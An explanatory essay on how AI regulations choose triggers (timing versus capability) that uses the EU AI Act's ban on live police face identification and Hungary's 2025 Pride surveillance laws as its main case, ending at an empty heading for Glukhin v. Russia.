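# Regulating AI by the timing of use or by capability

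## What a rule can be tied to, and how to test the choice

A legal rule applies only when a certain fact, called its trigger, is true. Sales tax falls due when a shop sells something, and a speed limit binds anyone who drives on that stretch of road. Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to choose a trigger, and many have chosen one based on timing. EU law restricts police far more tightly when they match faces against a database while the people are still in front of the camera than when they run the same search on last week's footage. Other laws begin to apply when a company releases an AI model, or when a model crosses a border. The alternative is to base the trigger on what a system can do, regardless of who uses it or when. Several AI companies have promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches a set level of skill at, say, helping someone make a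 biological weapon.

The choice of trigger matters a lot because harm can occur in cases that don't trigger the rule. Police can arrest the wrong person based on old footage as well as a live alert, and a model can do damage inside the company that built it before anyone outside has heard of it.

### Why lawmakers use stand-ins

A law could in principle limit risk directly. Aviation comes close to this with a US standard, cited by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, under which the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can work towards such a number because they have long records of how aircraft parts fail, but there is no such record for AI. Estimates of AI risks are still highly unreliable, and a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce low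 ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to rely mainly on a model's tested capabilities, which are easier to measure, and to use risk estimates to help decide how much capability is too much.

Capability is an indirect indicator of harm, because harm also depends heavily on who gets hold of the model and how well society can defend itself. Training compute, the number of calculations a developer spends on training a model, is even more indirect. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that more compute tends to lower a model's prediction errors, lower errors tend to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. These links are all loose, but a developer can work out training compute easily and early.

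Lawmakers were tying rules to easily checked stand-ins long before AI. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of the minimum driving age of sixteen. Lawmakers want responsible drivers, but a police officer cannot see whether someone is responsible, so the rule uses age, which anyone can check from a date of birth. The rule keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road (it is over-inclusive) and lets some reckless adults drive (it is under-inclusive). On Schauer's account, a generalisation of this kind becomes a rule only when officials follow it even in cases where it fails to serve its purpose. If they set it aside in those cases, it is a rule of thumb.

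*United States v. Locke*, one of Schauer's examples, shows how far this can go. A badly drafted statute required people to file papers "before December 31", and the plaintiffs filed on December 31. The drafters had almost certainly meant by the end of the year, but the US Supreme Court held the plaintiffs to the statute's wording.

A rule that covers too much seems easier to repair than one that covers too little. If a restaurant has a "No dogs allowed" sign, letting in a well-behaved guide dog looks like a modest exception, while using the sign to turn away a bear looks like making up a new rule. Schauer notes that this contrast depends on a view about which official errors are worse. Still, it suggests that a regulator who has defined a trigger too broadly can grant exemptions, while one who has defined it too narrowly may have to go back to the legislature.

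### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can also avoid choosing a single fact. Instead of limiting drivers to 55 miles per hour, they can tell them to drive safely and let a court decide afterwards what that meant. Legal scholars call the speed limit a rule and the instruction to drive safely a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by whether the law's content is determined before or after people act. Rules usually take more work to write, because someone has to decide in advance what the law requires. Standards usually take more work to follow and apply, because each person has to guess how an official will later judge the act, and each official has to judge it afresh. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

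A rule is most worth drafting when the same question keeps coming up. Police face searches seem to fit, since officers run them routinely and need to know beforehand whether they may. The most advanced AI models are a harder case, because there are few of them and each new one may differ from the last in important ways. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators of such models start mostly with broad principles, watch closely how companies apply them, and write more specific rules as knowledge grows. This advice rests on stated assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed instructions. Anyone who rejects those assumptions has reason to want more rules sooner. Principles also give developers less certainty than rules do and cost more to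 enforce.

A factor test lists several circumstances for an official to weigh, and it falls between the speed limit and "drive safely". A factor test for face searches might include the seriousness of the crime, the number of bystanders and the quality of the picture. It can follow the harm more closely than any single fact, but nobody knows the answer until someone has weighed the factors. Kaplow separates how complex a law is from when its content is decided, so a law with twenty conditions is still a rule, rather than a factor test, if the legislature has settled in advance what each combination means.

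The choice between a fixed trigger and a standard also affects who decides. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer defends rules as a way to divide power among decision-makers. A fixed trigger leaves the police officer or the AI company little to decide, while a standard gives them much of the decision, at least until a court or regulator reviews it.

### Four kinds of trigger

Some triggers depend on when someone uses an output. In many countries, a driver may not read a text message at the wheel but may read the same message after parking. Laws on live identification, which means matching faces while the people are still present, work the same way. The software may be identical to what police use to identify people later from recorded material.

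Other rules depend on the stage a product has reached. In many places, an inspector must approve a new house before anyone moves in, but builders can work inside it before then. An AI law that applies from release works the same way.

A transfer can also trigger a rule. Customs duty on wine, for example, falls due only when the wine crosses the border. With AI, the item transferred is often a file of model weights, the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, so an export control on them resembles a control on the machine itself.

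A rule tied to capability applies regardless of how the thing is actually used. In the European Union, for example, a scooter built to go faster than 45 kilometres per hour requires a motorcycle licence, even if its owner never rides above 30.

The moment of use, the stage and the transfer are all timing triggers, and lawmakers often combine them with capability. A compute threshold, which applies to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, is a proxy for capability because it measures the compute used in training rather than what the model can do. Some combinations have odd effects. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, uses a 12-month threshold to help define which systems count as frontier AI. The paper acknowledges that this is a weakness, since the definition would cover very few systems if growth in general capability scores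 slowed and many more if it sped up.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts at the request of the state's governor, sorts thresholds by whether they measure the developer (by headcount, for example), the cost of the model, the model's own properties, or its impact on the world. By default, the report recommends matching the measure to the purpose of the rule. If lawmakers fear the misuse of a particular skill, they should test models for that skill. Headcount is a poor measure by this standard because it could miss a fairly small company with a highly influential model, such as China's DeepSeek, but cover a large manufacturer that is only trying out AI.

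### How a face search works

A face search starts with a picture, such as a still from a shop's camera or a frame of live video. Software finds the face and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people. The system compares the template with those in a reference database, which might hold custody photographs or, in live use, a watchlist of people the police want to find. It gives each comparison a similarity score and reports those that score above the operator's cut-off as possible matches. A lower cut-off misses fewer wanted people but flags more strangers, and a higher one does the reverse, although better software reduces both errors.

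This is identification, which compares one face with many to find out who someone is. Verification makes a single comparison to check that a person is who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone or walks through a passport gate. The person usually knows about it and cooperates. Identification also makes more comparisons, so there are more chances of a false match. Suppose that two strangers have a one in 100,000 chance of scoring above the cut-off (an invented figure). A stranger who picks up a phone then has that chance of unlocking it, but a search of a database of a million strangers will produce about ten false matches on average. Live identification compares each passer-by with every face on a watchlist, so 10,000 passers-by and a watchlist of 1,000 faces lead to ten million comparisons and, at the same error rate, about 100 false matches.

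### The stages of a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It is first trained, mostly by learning to predict the next fragment of text. The K2 Team, a group at a university in Abu Dhabi, documented this process in unusual detail in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Its largest model learned from 15.1 trillion text fragments in the main run and about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen ones after that, followed by some 13 days of further training on skills such as searching and using tools. Testing measures what the model can do and how safely it behaves. The next stage is internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The model already does real work at this stage. On release, people outside the company get access,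 either through its own service or because it publishes the weights. Not every model goes through all of these stages, and the order isn't strict. The K2 Team ran tests throughout and used the results to adjust later training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes stages that often overlap and continue into monitoring and updates after release. A law that applies from one stage onwards therefore has to define where that stage begins, even though the process may have no obvious break there.

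### Five tests for a trigger

Coverage and excess put numbers on Schauer's two kinds of misfire. Coverage is the share of harmful cases that a trigger catches, and excess is the share of caught cases that are harmless:

coverage = harmful cases the trigger catches ÷ all harmful cases

excess = harmless cases the trigger catches ÷ all cases the trigger catches

In an invented example, a police force runs 1,000 face searches in a year, and 100 of them do harm, for instance because officers stop the wrong person. The law applies only to the 200 searches that are live, and 60 of those do harm.

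| Invented figures | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live searches | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Later searches | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| All searches | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%. Excess is 140 ÷ 200, or 70%. A law that applied to every search would have full coverage, but its excess would rise to 90%. In this example 30% of live searches do harm, compared with only 5% of later ones, so the trigger picks out the more dangerous activity, but it doesn't cover 40 harmful searches.

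Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the law requires. Filling in 140 needless forms is a nuisance, but a ban would stop 140 harmless searches, some of which might have found a missing child. Heim and Koessler draw the same lesson for AI models. They recommend tying light, provisional duties to crude measures and reserving burdensome duties for measures that track risk more closely. The fractions also count every harmful case equally, which makes little sense if one missed model could do more damage than all the others together. In practice, the number of harmful cases is often unknown, so coverage has to be estimated from how the harm comes about.

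Avoidance is how easily someone can escape a trigger without reducing the harm. Police may escape a rule on live searches by waiting ten minutes and searching the recording, but the person in the picture faces much the same risk of a false match. A training compute threshold is harder to avoid. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, but might lower a score on one benchmark and keep nearly all of the capability. They treat better training methods, which achieve the same capability with less compute, as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That seems right about motives, but the model still falls below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that existing compute thresholds also miss capability gained from the way people run a model after training, because they count only training compute.

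Observability is whether an outsider can tell that the trigger has been met. Release is easy to observe because customers, researchers and journalists notice it. Internal deployment produces no such signals, as Kwon and Casper point out, and regulators mostly learn what the company chooses to tell them. This problem is worst when companies decide for themselves whether a law applies to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites earlier AI rules in New York, where that arrangement led to "widespread null compliance".

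Lead time is how long before the harm the trigger takes effect. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test the finished model only after training and count users only after release. The facts closest to the harm therefore tend to be known last, which is too late for some duties. For example, a developer cannot choose different training data for a model the public is already using.

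## The European ban on live face identification by police

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits a short list of practices, including live identification by police in public places (Article 5(1)(h)). Police may still run the same software on recordings from those places, under lighter conditions that do not apply yet. The ban is one of the clearest examples in AI law of a rule triggered by timing, because the two kinds of search can differ only in the length of a delay.

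### Five conditions

The ban applies only when five conditions are all met. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) explain each condition with examples. The guidelines aren't binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in its overview *Prohibited practices*, but national authorities are likely to use them as a starting point.

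The ban's first condition is that the police are using a system for remote biometric identification. That excludes verification, such as the face check at a passport gate. "Remote" means that the person plays no active part. A ceiling camera in a metro station is remote, but a ticket gate that opens when a passenger steps up and presents their face is not. The camera would still be remote if a sign announced it, because passengers who read the sign haven't chosen to take part. The definition also includes systems that recognise people by their voice or the way they walk.

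The second condition is that somebody uses the system, so companies may sell live systems and police may install them. In one of the Commission's examples, a city puts cameras capable of live identification near places of worship, doctors' offices and venues popular with LGBT people. Installing the cameras does not breach the Act, and the ban applies only when police start identifying passers-by indiscriminately. A rule based on capability would have applied from the day the cameras were installed.

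The use must also happen in "real time". This is the timing trigger, and it is much harder to pin down than the rest.

The fourth condition is that the space is publicly accessible, meaning a physical place open to an indefinite number of people, whoever owns it and whether or not visitors need a ticket. This includes shops, stadiums and concert halls, but not prisons, workplaces with badge entry or online chat rooms. In an airport, the ban covers the departure hall but not passport control.

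Finally, the ban covers only searches made for law enforcement. A shopping centre that looks for shoplifters for itself falls outside the ban, but if the police entrust it with the same search, the ban applies. Private users still have to follow data-protection law, which can be just as strict. In the Netherlands, it prevented a supermarket from using live face recognition against shoplifters.

### Exceptions and authorisation

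The Act allows live identification for three purposes, and only where it is strictly necessary. Police may look for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for a suspect in one of 16 groups of serious crimes, which include murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, as long as the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

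The Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. Police at a city festival cannot scan everyone at the entrances in the hope of catching people with outstanding warrants. They may be able to scan for one man wanted for drug trafficking if they have his photograph and reason to believe he will be there. Police also cannot use a general watchlist at a football match, even if it includes some people for whom a live search would be lawful.

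Even when a use fits an exception, the country must have passed a law that allows it. Countries may allow fewer kinds of use than the Act does, or none. The police force must have assessed the effects on fundamental rights and registered the system in a non-public part of an EU database. A court or an independent authority must then authorise each use and limit its area, its duration and the people sought. A force that already has suitable cameras at a railway station still needs new authorisation when it learns that a terrorist is arriving by train. The Commission doubts that a prosecutor or investigating judge who supervises the police work involved is independent enough to authorise the use.

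In an emergency, police may start first and request authorisation without undue delay, at the latest within 24 hours. The 24 hours generally start when police have switched on the cameras and the system makes its first comparison. If the authority refuses, police must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. But many live operations will be over in less than a day, and deleting the data does not undo an arrest. Much therefore depends on how strictly courts apply the definition of urgency, which covers only cases where police could not in practice have obtained permission beforehand.

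After each use, police must notify the data-protection authority and the regulator that enforces the Act. They may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on a match from the system.

### The lighter rules for later searches

The Act permits later identification under conditions set out in Article 26(10). As adopted in 2024, the provision requires police searching for a suspect or a convicted person to request authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. They do not have to show that the matter was urgent. The offence can be any crime, however minor, but each use must be strictly necessary for investigating it.

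Police need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This is a large exemption because it covers one of the most obvious reasons to run a face search, which is to find the name of a robber filmed by a shop's camera.

Police also may not use later identification in an untargeted way, with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of a crime or a particular missing person. As with live use, a match alone cannot justify a decision against someone.

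| | Live identification | Later identification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Permitted, with conditions |
| National law under the Act | Necessary before any use | Optional, to make the rules stricter |
| Suspects police may look for | Those in 16 groups of serious crimes | Those in any crime |
| Who authorises | A court or an independent authority | A court, or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review |
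| When police must ask | Beforehand, or within 24 hours in an emergency | Beforehand or within 48 hours |
| Use without authorisation | None | Initial identification of a potential suspect |
| Date of application | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

### How long is a significant delay?

Under Article 3(42), a system is "real-time" if it captures biometric data, compares it and identifies people without a significant delay. Limited short delays still count as real time, so that police cannot escape the ban by adding one. Article 3(43) classes every other remote system as "post". The Act doesn't define a significant delay in minutes.

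Recital 17, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the Act, repeats that minor delays must not be used to get around the rules. It describes later identification as using pictures or video that existed before anyone used the system on the people in them. Video recorded five seconds earlier also fits, so this description only partly separates later identification from live identification with a minor delay.

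The Commission's most practical guidance is in paragraph 310 of its guidelines. It reasons that only timing can distinguish live from later identification, because the same devices increasingly do both. It considers a delay significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, likewise treats the delay as a question of fact, so a short pause added on purpose would not take a search outside the ban.

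Suppose a camera films a woman in a town square at noon, and the police compare her face with a database to learn her name. Whether they search at noon or later, the camera, the software, the database and the chance of a false match are the same.

A search after five seconds is live, and she is almost certainly still in the square. The police are breaking the law unless the search falls under an exception, a national law allows it, and they either have an authorisation or are acting in an emergency.

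Suppose the police try to identify a woman ten minutes after a camera films her in a square at noon. Whether the ban applies depends on why she was there. If she was crossing the square to catch a bus, she has probably gone, and the police are carrying out later identification. If she came for a rally that lasts until two, she is probably still there and the ban probably applies. A search of everyone in the noon footage would then count as live identification for the people at the rally and later identification for the commuters who walked past.

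After two hours, the rally is breaking up and most searches would count as later identification. In a similar example from the Commission, a camera films people arriving at a concert, an incident happens, and police search the footage after the concert ends. This search counts as later identification. A search during the interval, with the audience still in the building, would have been much closer to a live search.

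A search run two weeks after the footage was recorded is clearly later identification. Once Article 26(10) applies, the rules will depend on why the police are searching. If footage of a square shows a woman breaking a window and the police don't know who she is, they can search without authorisation. If they already suspect her by name and want to trace her through footage from other cameras, they must request authorisation. If they know only that she was in the square, and have no crime or threat in mind, they may not search at all.

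Paragraph 310 connects the delay to something that matters, because police can stop someone on the spot only if the person is still there. But it makes the law depend on the movements of someone the police have not yet identified. The words "at least" also mean that other delays could be significant, so a search might count as later identification even if the person hasn't moved. Officers can therefore be less sure in advance which rules apply than drivers can be about a speed limit.

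Networks of cameras make it harder to distinguish live identification from later identification. If software searched the footage from every camera in a town ten minutes after recording it, most people would have left each spot by then, so no single search would look live. Yet the results together would show where people were ten minutes earlier. Recital 17 is a good reason to call this evasion, and Recital 95 adds that the conditions for later identification should not provide a way round the live ban. But recitals guide how a law is interpreted and impose no duties of their own, so a court would have to decide the question by interpreting the phrase "significant delay".

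### The case for treating live use differently

The EU's reasons are in Recital 32. Live identification may affect the private life of much of the population, make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from joining assemblies. Inaccurate systems can produce biased results. Because the effects are immediate, there are few opportunities to check or correct a result.

Immediacy is the most convincing of these reasons for a timing trigger. When a live system reports a match, an officer nearby has perhaps a minute to decide whether to stop the woman in the square. If she is on her way to the rally, stopping her makes her miss it, and police who identify the organisers beforehand may prevent the rally altogether. A search two weeks later cannot do either, and it leaves time to compare other photographs or find out whether she was somewhere else. Police may not use that time to check,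 however, and they have also arrested the wrong people after searching recorded footage.

The argument about feeling watched is weaker. The woman sees the same camera whether police search its footage immediately or next month, and she can't tell which they will do. A ban on live searches should reassure her if she is afraid of being stopped on the way to the rally, but not if she is afraid that her employer or the government will learn she was there.

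The number of people affected doesn't clearly separate live from later use either. A live system has to process the face of everyone who walks past. With recordings, the number depends on the kind of search. If detectives compare a robber's face from a video with custody photographs, they need to process only one face from the street. But if they search a day's footage for a suspect whose photograph they already have, they process the face of everyone the cameras filmed, just as a live system would. The Act treats both as later identification, although Recital 95 calls for searches to be targeted and to use a closed set of lawfully acquired footage.

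The same software can make the same mistakes on a recording, so bias isn't specific to live use either. The recital therefore gives one strong reason for a stricter rule on live searches and several reasons for regulating face searches of any kind.

### The case against the line

Two EU data-protection bodies rejected the distinction between live and later identification in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed it. They were the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions. Their Joint Opinion 5/2021 pointed out that a mass identification system can identify thousands of people in a few hours, and that identifying people later is not always less intrusive than doing it live. They expected later identification at political protests to deter people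 from taking part. They called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in public places, whatever the purpose.

Biometric Update reported in *How to amend the EU AI Act for human rights* that European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, also challenged the definition, followed by the Brussels branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT Europe). An opinion article in Euronews (2023) argued that extra processing time does not make later searches less harmful, because it does nothing about the loss of anonymity or the pressure on people's freedoms, and creates further problems. After the negotiations, CDT Europe (2024) still regarded later identification as a serious concern, despite the safeguards in the final text.

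These objections show that identifying people later, from recordings, is not mild. Live identification could still be worse, because an officer may have only a minute to decide what to do. Someone who accepts both points would keep the ban and tighten the rules for recordings, which the Act allows each country to do. The worry about protests also depends less on when police identify people than on what they are investigating. A test that weighs several factors, like the one Britain is planning, could include that directly.

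A US Supreme Court case about phone records suggests one way that searching recordings can be worse than searching live. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators of a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone, nearly 13,000 points, without a warrant. The Court held by five votes to four that this was a search under the US Constitution and that police generally need a warrant for it. Part of the reasoning was that stored records let police reconstruct a person's past movements. Officers who tail a suspect learn only what happens after they choose whom to follow. With phone records, they can trace someone they didn't suspect at the time, because the phone company has in effect been following every customer.

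Police can use recorded faces in the same way. A live system compares the woman in the square with that day's watchlist, and if she isn't on it, the police learn nothing about her. With a recording, they can become interested in her a month later and find out where she was at noon that day. The comparison with phones is limited, since a phone goes nearly everywhere with its owner while cameras cover only some places. The Court also expressed no view on live phone tracking and did not question ordinary security cameras, so it never decided that past movements deserve more protection than present ones. But its reasoning implies that the danger grows with the amount of footage and how long it is kept. Article 26(10) does not directly limit either, and requires only that each use be strictly necessary.

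Gikay (2022), a legal scholar writing while the Act was still a draft, raised the opposite objection and argued against a full ban on live use. Such a ban could hinder police in a kidnapping, for example. If someone is driving an abducted child to another town, searching recordings the next day may be too late, while a live search along the likely route would affect other travellers only briefly. This is a good argument for having exceptions, and the Act has one for this case, but it is a weaker argument for broad exceptions. Every exception also gives police a reason to have the cameras, software and databases ready in advance. Once a city has them, wider use requires only a change in the law or a lenient authority, and opponents of any live use can fairly object to that risk.

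### Two different starting dates

The ban on live use has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act's penalty rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but people could ask a national court to enforce the ban before then. A year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5, according to another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

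Article 26(10) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed it until 2 December 2027. The postponement follows from the new version of Article 113, which delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. That list includes remote biometric identification, and Article 26 is in Section 3. *Article 26*, an annotated copy of the provision on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the same date. The delay also affects Article 14, in Section 2, under which two competent people must normally confirm a match before police act on it.

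Some police forces may have even longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111(2), the high-risk rules do not immediately cover systems that were on the market before December 2027, unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The delay also covers new copies of an old model, as long as the design stays the same. On this wording, a police force could buy an unchanged system in 2029 and not have to follow Article 26(10) until August 2030.

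The European Union justified the postponement by pointing out that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. Those are good reasons to give manufacturers more time to test and document their products. They are less persuasive as reasons for delaying a duty to ask a judge, which needs no technical standard and, in most countries, no new institution.

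Until the new dates, later searches mainly come under Article 10 of the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data-protection law for police, and the national laws that implement it. Police may process biometric data only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards for the people concerned. In Kaplow's terms, this requirement is a standard, though it can still be demanding. The Commission doubts that this standard allows police to identify someone merely for organising a protest without notifying the town. That doubt became more pressing in 2025, when Hungary authorised face recognition against people at banned assemblies.

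EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* goes further, arguing that police use of later identification is in effect banned until a country brings its law into line with the Act's conditions. The text of the Act gives this little support. Article 5(5) requires a national law before police can use live identification, but Article 26(10) sets no such requirement for later identification and lets countries adopt stricter rules. EDRi has a better argument under the directive, since police who process biometric data without a basis in national law may be acting unlawfully regardless of the AI Act.

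### The five tests

The ban's coverage and excess depend on what counts as harm. If harm means being stopped on the spot or kept away from a protest, the ban covers the police searches most likely to cause it, but its excess is probably high because most live searches end without a stop. If harm means losing one's anonymity in public, every live search does some harm, so excess falls to almost nothing. Coverage also falls, because searches of recorded crowd footage do the same harm and the ban covers none of them.

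Two of the Commission's examples show how a ban based on timing can prohibit a narrow search and allow a broad one. In the first, police look for a burglar in a single neighbourhood over one weekend, using pictures of people who resemble a sketch based on witnesses' descriptions. The ban applies because burglary is not on the list of serious crimes. In the second, police compare footage from cameras across a city and its metro with photographs on social media to identify the organiser of a protest. The only offence is failing to notify the authorities, which carries a maximum sentence of six months. Article 5 does not prohibit this search, because the police are using recordings.

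Police can easily avoid the ban when they only need to identify someone, not stop them, because they can wait until the crowd has left. Waiting doesn't help officers who are looking for an armed man in a park. The ban is therefore hardest to avoid in emergencies, where the exceptions often allow live use anyway, and easiest to avoid at protests, where police may be content to identify people afterwards.

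Outsiders have little way to observe how police use face identification. Anyone in the square can see the camera, but they cannot tell whether identification software is running or how old the footage is when police search it. The public cannot see the register of police systems, and the Commission's annual reports on live use will contain aggregated data without sensitive operational details. Regulators should eventually be able to see more, because identification systems will have to log when each use starts and ends. Comparing that log with the time on the footage would reveal the delay. This logging duty has also moved to December 2027.

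Planned live operations allow good lead time, because the police must assess the effects and get permission before they start. In an emergency, they can request permission up to 24 hours after the first face comparison, by which time they may already have stopped the wrong person. For searches that are not live, the Act will allow up to 48 hours, and it will not require a request when detectives are first identifying an unknown suspect.

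## Protest surveillance in Hungary and Russia

On 18 March 2025, about six weeks after the European ban on live identification took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law that in effect outlawed Pride marches. The law, adopted while Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party had a majority, also allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who had attended one. Whether the European ban prohibited this depended largely on how quickly the police would run their searches, though the speed may have mattered much less to people deciding whether to march.

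### The March 2025 amendments

Hungary's parliament changed three laws within 24 hours, without public debate, and the changes took effect on 15 April 2025. The new assembly law banned gatherings that conflicted with a 2021 child-protection law, which restricted minors' access to content depicting or promoting homosexuality or gender change. Attending a banned assembly became an infraction, an offence less serious than a crime, with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The third change allowed police to use face recognition for every kind of infraction, including jaywalking. Previously, as EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary* explains, they could use it only for infractions that carry a custodial sentence.

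Other rules make the threat harder to escape. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), written with two other Hungarian rights groups for a United Nations expert, notes that the state can collect these fines like unpaid taxes after 30 days, even during an appeal. Organisers of a banned assembly risk up to a year in prison. Covering one's face at a protest, even a lawful one, carries the same penalty, so protesters cannot legally use the simplest defence against a camera.

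### Two ways to search for a face

Hungary has a national register of face templates made from the photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences, and from criminal and asylum records. Unlike a watchlist, it includes people the police have never been interested in. The face-recognition act provides two ways to search it.

Under section 12, the police send a picture to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. Experts there convert it into a template and compare it with the register. They may request the original photographs from the relevant government database. The result counts as a match only if two experts independently agree. The institute then sends the police a code that leads to the person's record.

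Section 12/A, which applies to infractions and identity checks, leaves out the experts. The police connect directly to the system and submit a still image, perhaps from a security camera or their own video of a march. Software makes the template and returns codes for the five closest matches. An officer decides which of the five might be the suspect and obtains the photographs from the government databases.

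The second procedure can be much faster because nobody outside the police has to look at the picture. A march usually lasts for hours, so an officer who submits a frame from the first half hour could have a name while the person is still walking. Section 12/A doesn't require the police to wait until the crowd disperses, though under the act they could also run the same search a month later.

### Would the searches be live?

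A week after the vote, a European Commission spokesperson told Euronews that the plan's legality under the AI Act would depend on whether Hungarian police identified people in real time or after the event. The spokesperson said later identification was a high-risk use with its own requirements. In *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*, Zsiros also quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament. Benifei called the plan illegal, saying the Act forbids using biometric cameras on peaceful protesters who have no link to serious crime, but that ban covers only live identification.

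The Commission's answer did little to reassure marchers. According to the article, the rules on later identification would start to apply that August, after the march, but they still do not apply. In June 2025, Hungarian police who waited until everyone had left to identify them would have faced no specific limits under the AI Act, only data-protection law. Even when the rules apply, they may not help much, because they exempt the first identification of a suspect from verifiable facts. If attending is the offence, a video of someone attending seems to be such a fact.

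EDRi, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and two other groups argued that the Hungarian system should count as live. They relied partly on the Commission's guidance that a delay is significant once the person has probably left. If police can identify people from video during a march, most of those people will still be there. The system analyses still images one at a time, but this makes no difference because the Act's definition concerns the delay, not the image format.

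This reasoning is sound if the facts are right, but EDRi marked three of them as assumptions:

- that police can open infraction proceedings on the spot
- that they can already be connected to the system during a demonstration, without having to request access afterwards
- that the images come from police video of the assembly

The third is the best supported. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, police film almost all assemblies continuously, using drones and camera vehicles at the largest. The first is plausible too, because the law doesn't specify how proceedings must start or how many people a single case can include. The second is harder to check. Between March and July 2025 the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked the police, the forensic institute and other authorities how the system worked, but they refused to disclose its processing speed, capacity or accuracy. The public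 therefore doesn't know how long a search takes, the most important fact for deciding whether it is live.

EDRi also has an argument that doesn't depend on those facts. It points out that the Hungarian act does not exclude live searches, and argues that the act could therefore allow a system capable of them. This argument is about capability, so it fits awkwardly with a ban that applies only to use. It is stronger as a criticism of Hungary's legislation, which authorises searches for trivial offences without ruling out the live searches that EU law prohibits.

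Another difficulty is that the ban covers searches for law enforcement, which the Act defines in terms of criminal offences, and Hungary classes attendance as an infraction. EDRi replies that European courts look beyond a country's label to the nature of the offence and the penalty, and that these fines are meant to punish. It adds that a search for the organisers, who are accused of a crime, would also capture everyone else's faces. EDRi seems right, because otherwise a government could escape the ban by downgrading an offence, and suspected jaywalkers would have less protection than suspected burglars.

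### What a marcher fears

Liberties' *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* predicts that many people will stay away from a protest if they know police might scan, identify and punish them for attending. Police have to scan people during the march, but they can identify and punish them later. The fine is the same whether an officer issues it in the street or it arrives by post two weeks later, and people can consider both possibilities when deciding whether to go.

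Later identification could even deter more people, because police can identify far more marchers from a recording than they can stop in person. Suppose that 100,000 people attend a banned march and the fine is €500 (only the fine is a real figure). If officers can stop only 100 of them, each marcher has a one in 1,000 chance of being fined, so the expected fine is 50 cents. If police later identify 40,000 people from video and fine them all, the expected fine is €200. The number of fines would then be limited by how many cases police could process. When the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked how police would handle thousands of simultaneous cases, the authorities replied only that the law allows them to merge related ones.

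Marchers may fear exposure more than the fine, because attendance at Pride can suggest a person's sexual orientation or political views. For someone who keeps these private at home, a letter from the police two weeks later may be worse than being stopped in a crowd of strangers. Live identification adds the risk of a stop during the march, so the difference between live and later searches matters to marchers who fear being stopped, but not to those who fear only the fine or the letter.

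The evidence on whether people stayed away is mixed. Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 as a city government event, and *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), estimates that a record 200,000 to 300,000 people marched. ECNL also reports sightings of face-recognition vans there and at the Pride march in Pécs. The threat clearly did not prevent a large turnout in Budapest, but the ban itself probably drew people who wanted to protest against the government, and a headcount cannot show who stayed at home. The authorities said they would not open infraction cases against the Budapest participants.

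The handling of the Pride march in Pécs on 4 October 2025 was closer to what lawmakers intended. No city government protected the march, and according to EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025), it was the first event to fall fully under the new laws. The police banned it, and Hungary's supreme court upheld the ban. The organiser held it anyway, and the police questioned him as a criminal suspect.

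### *Glukhin v. Russia*

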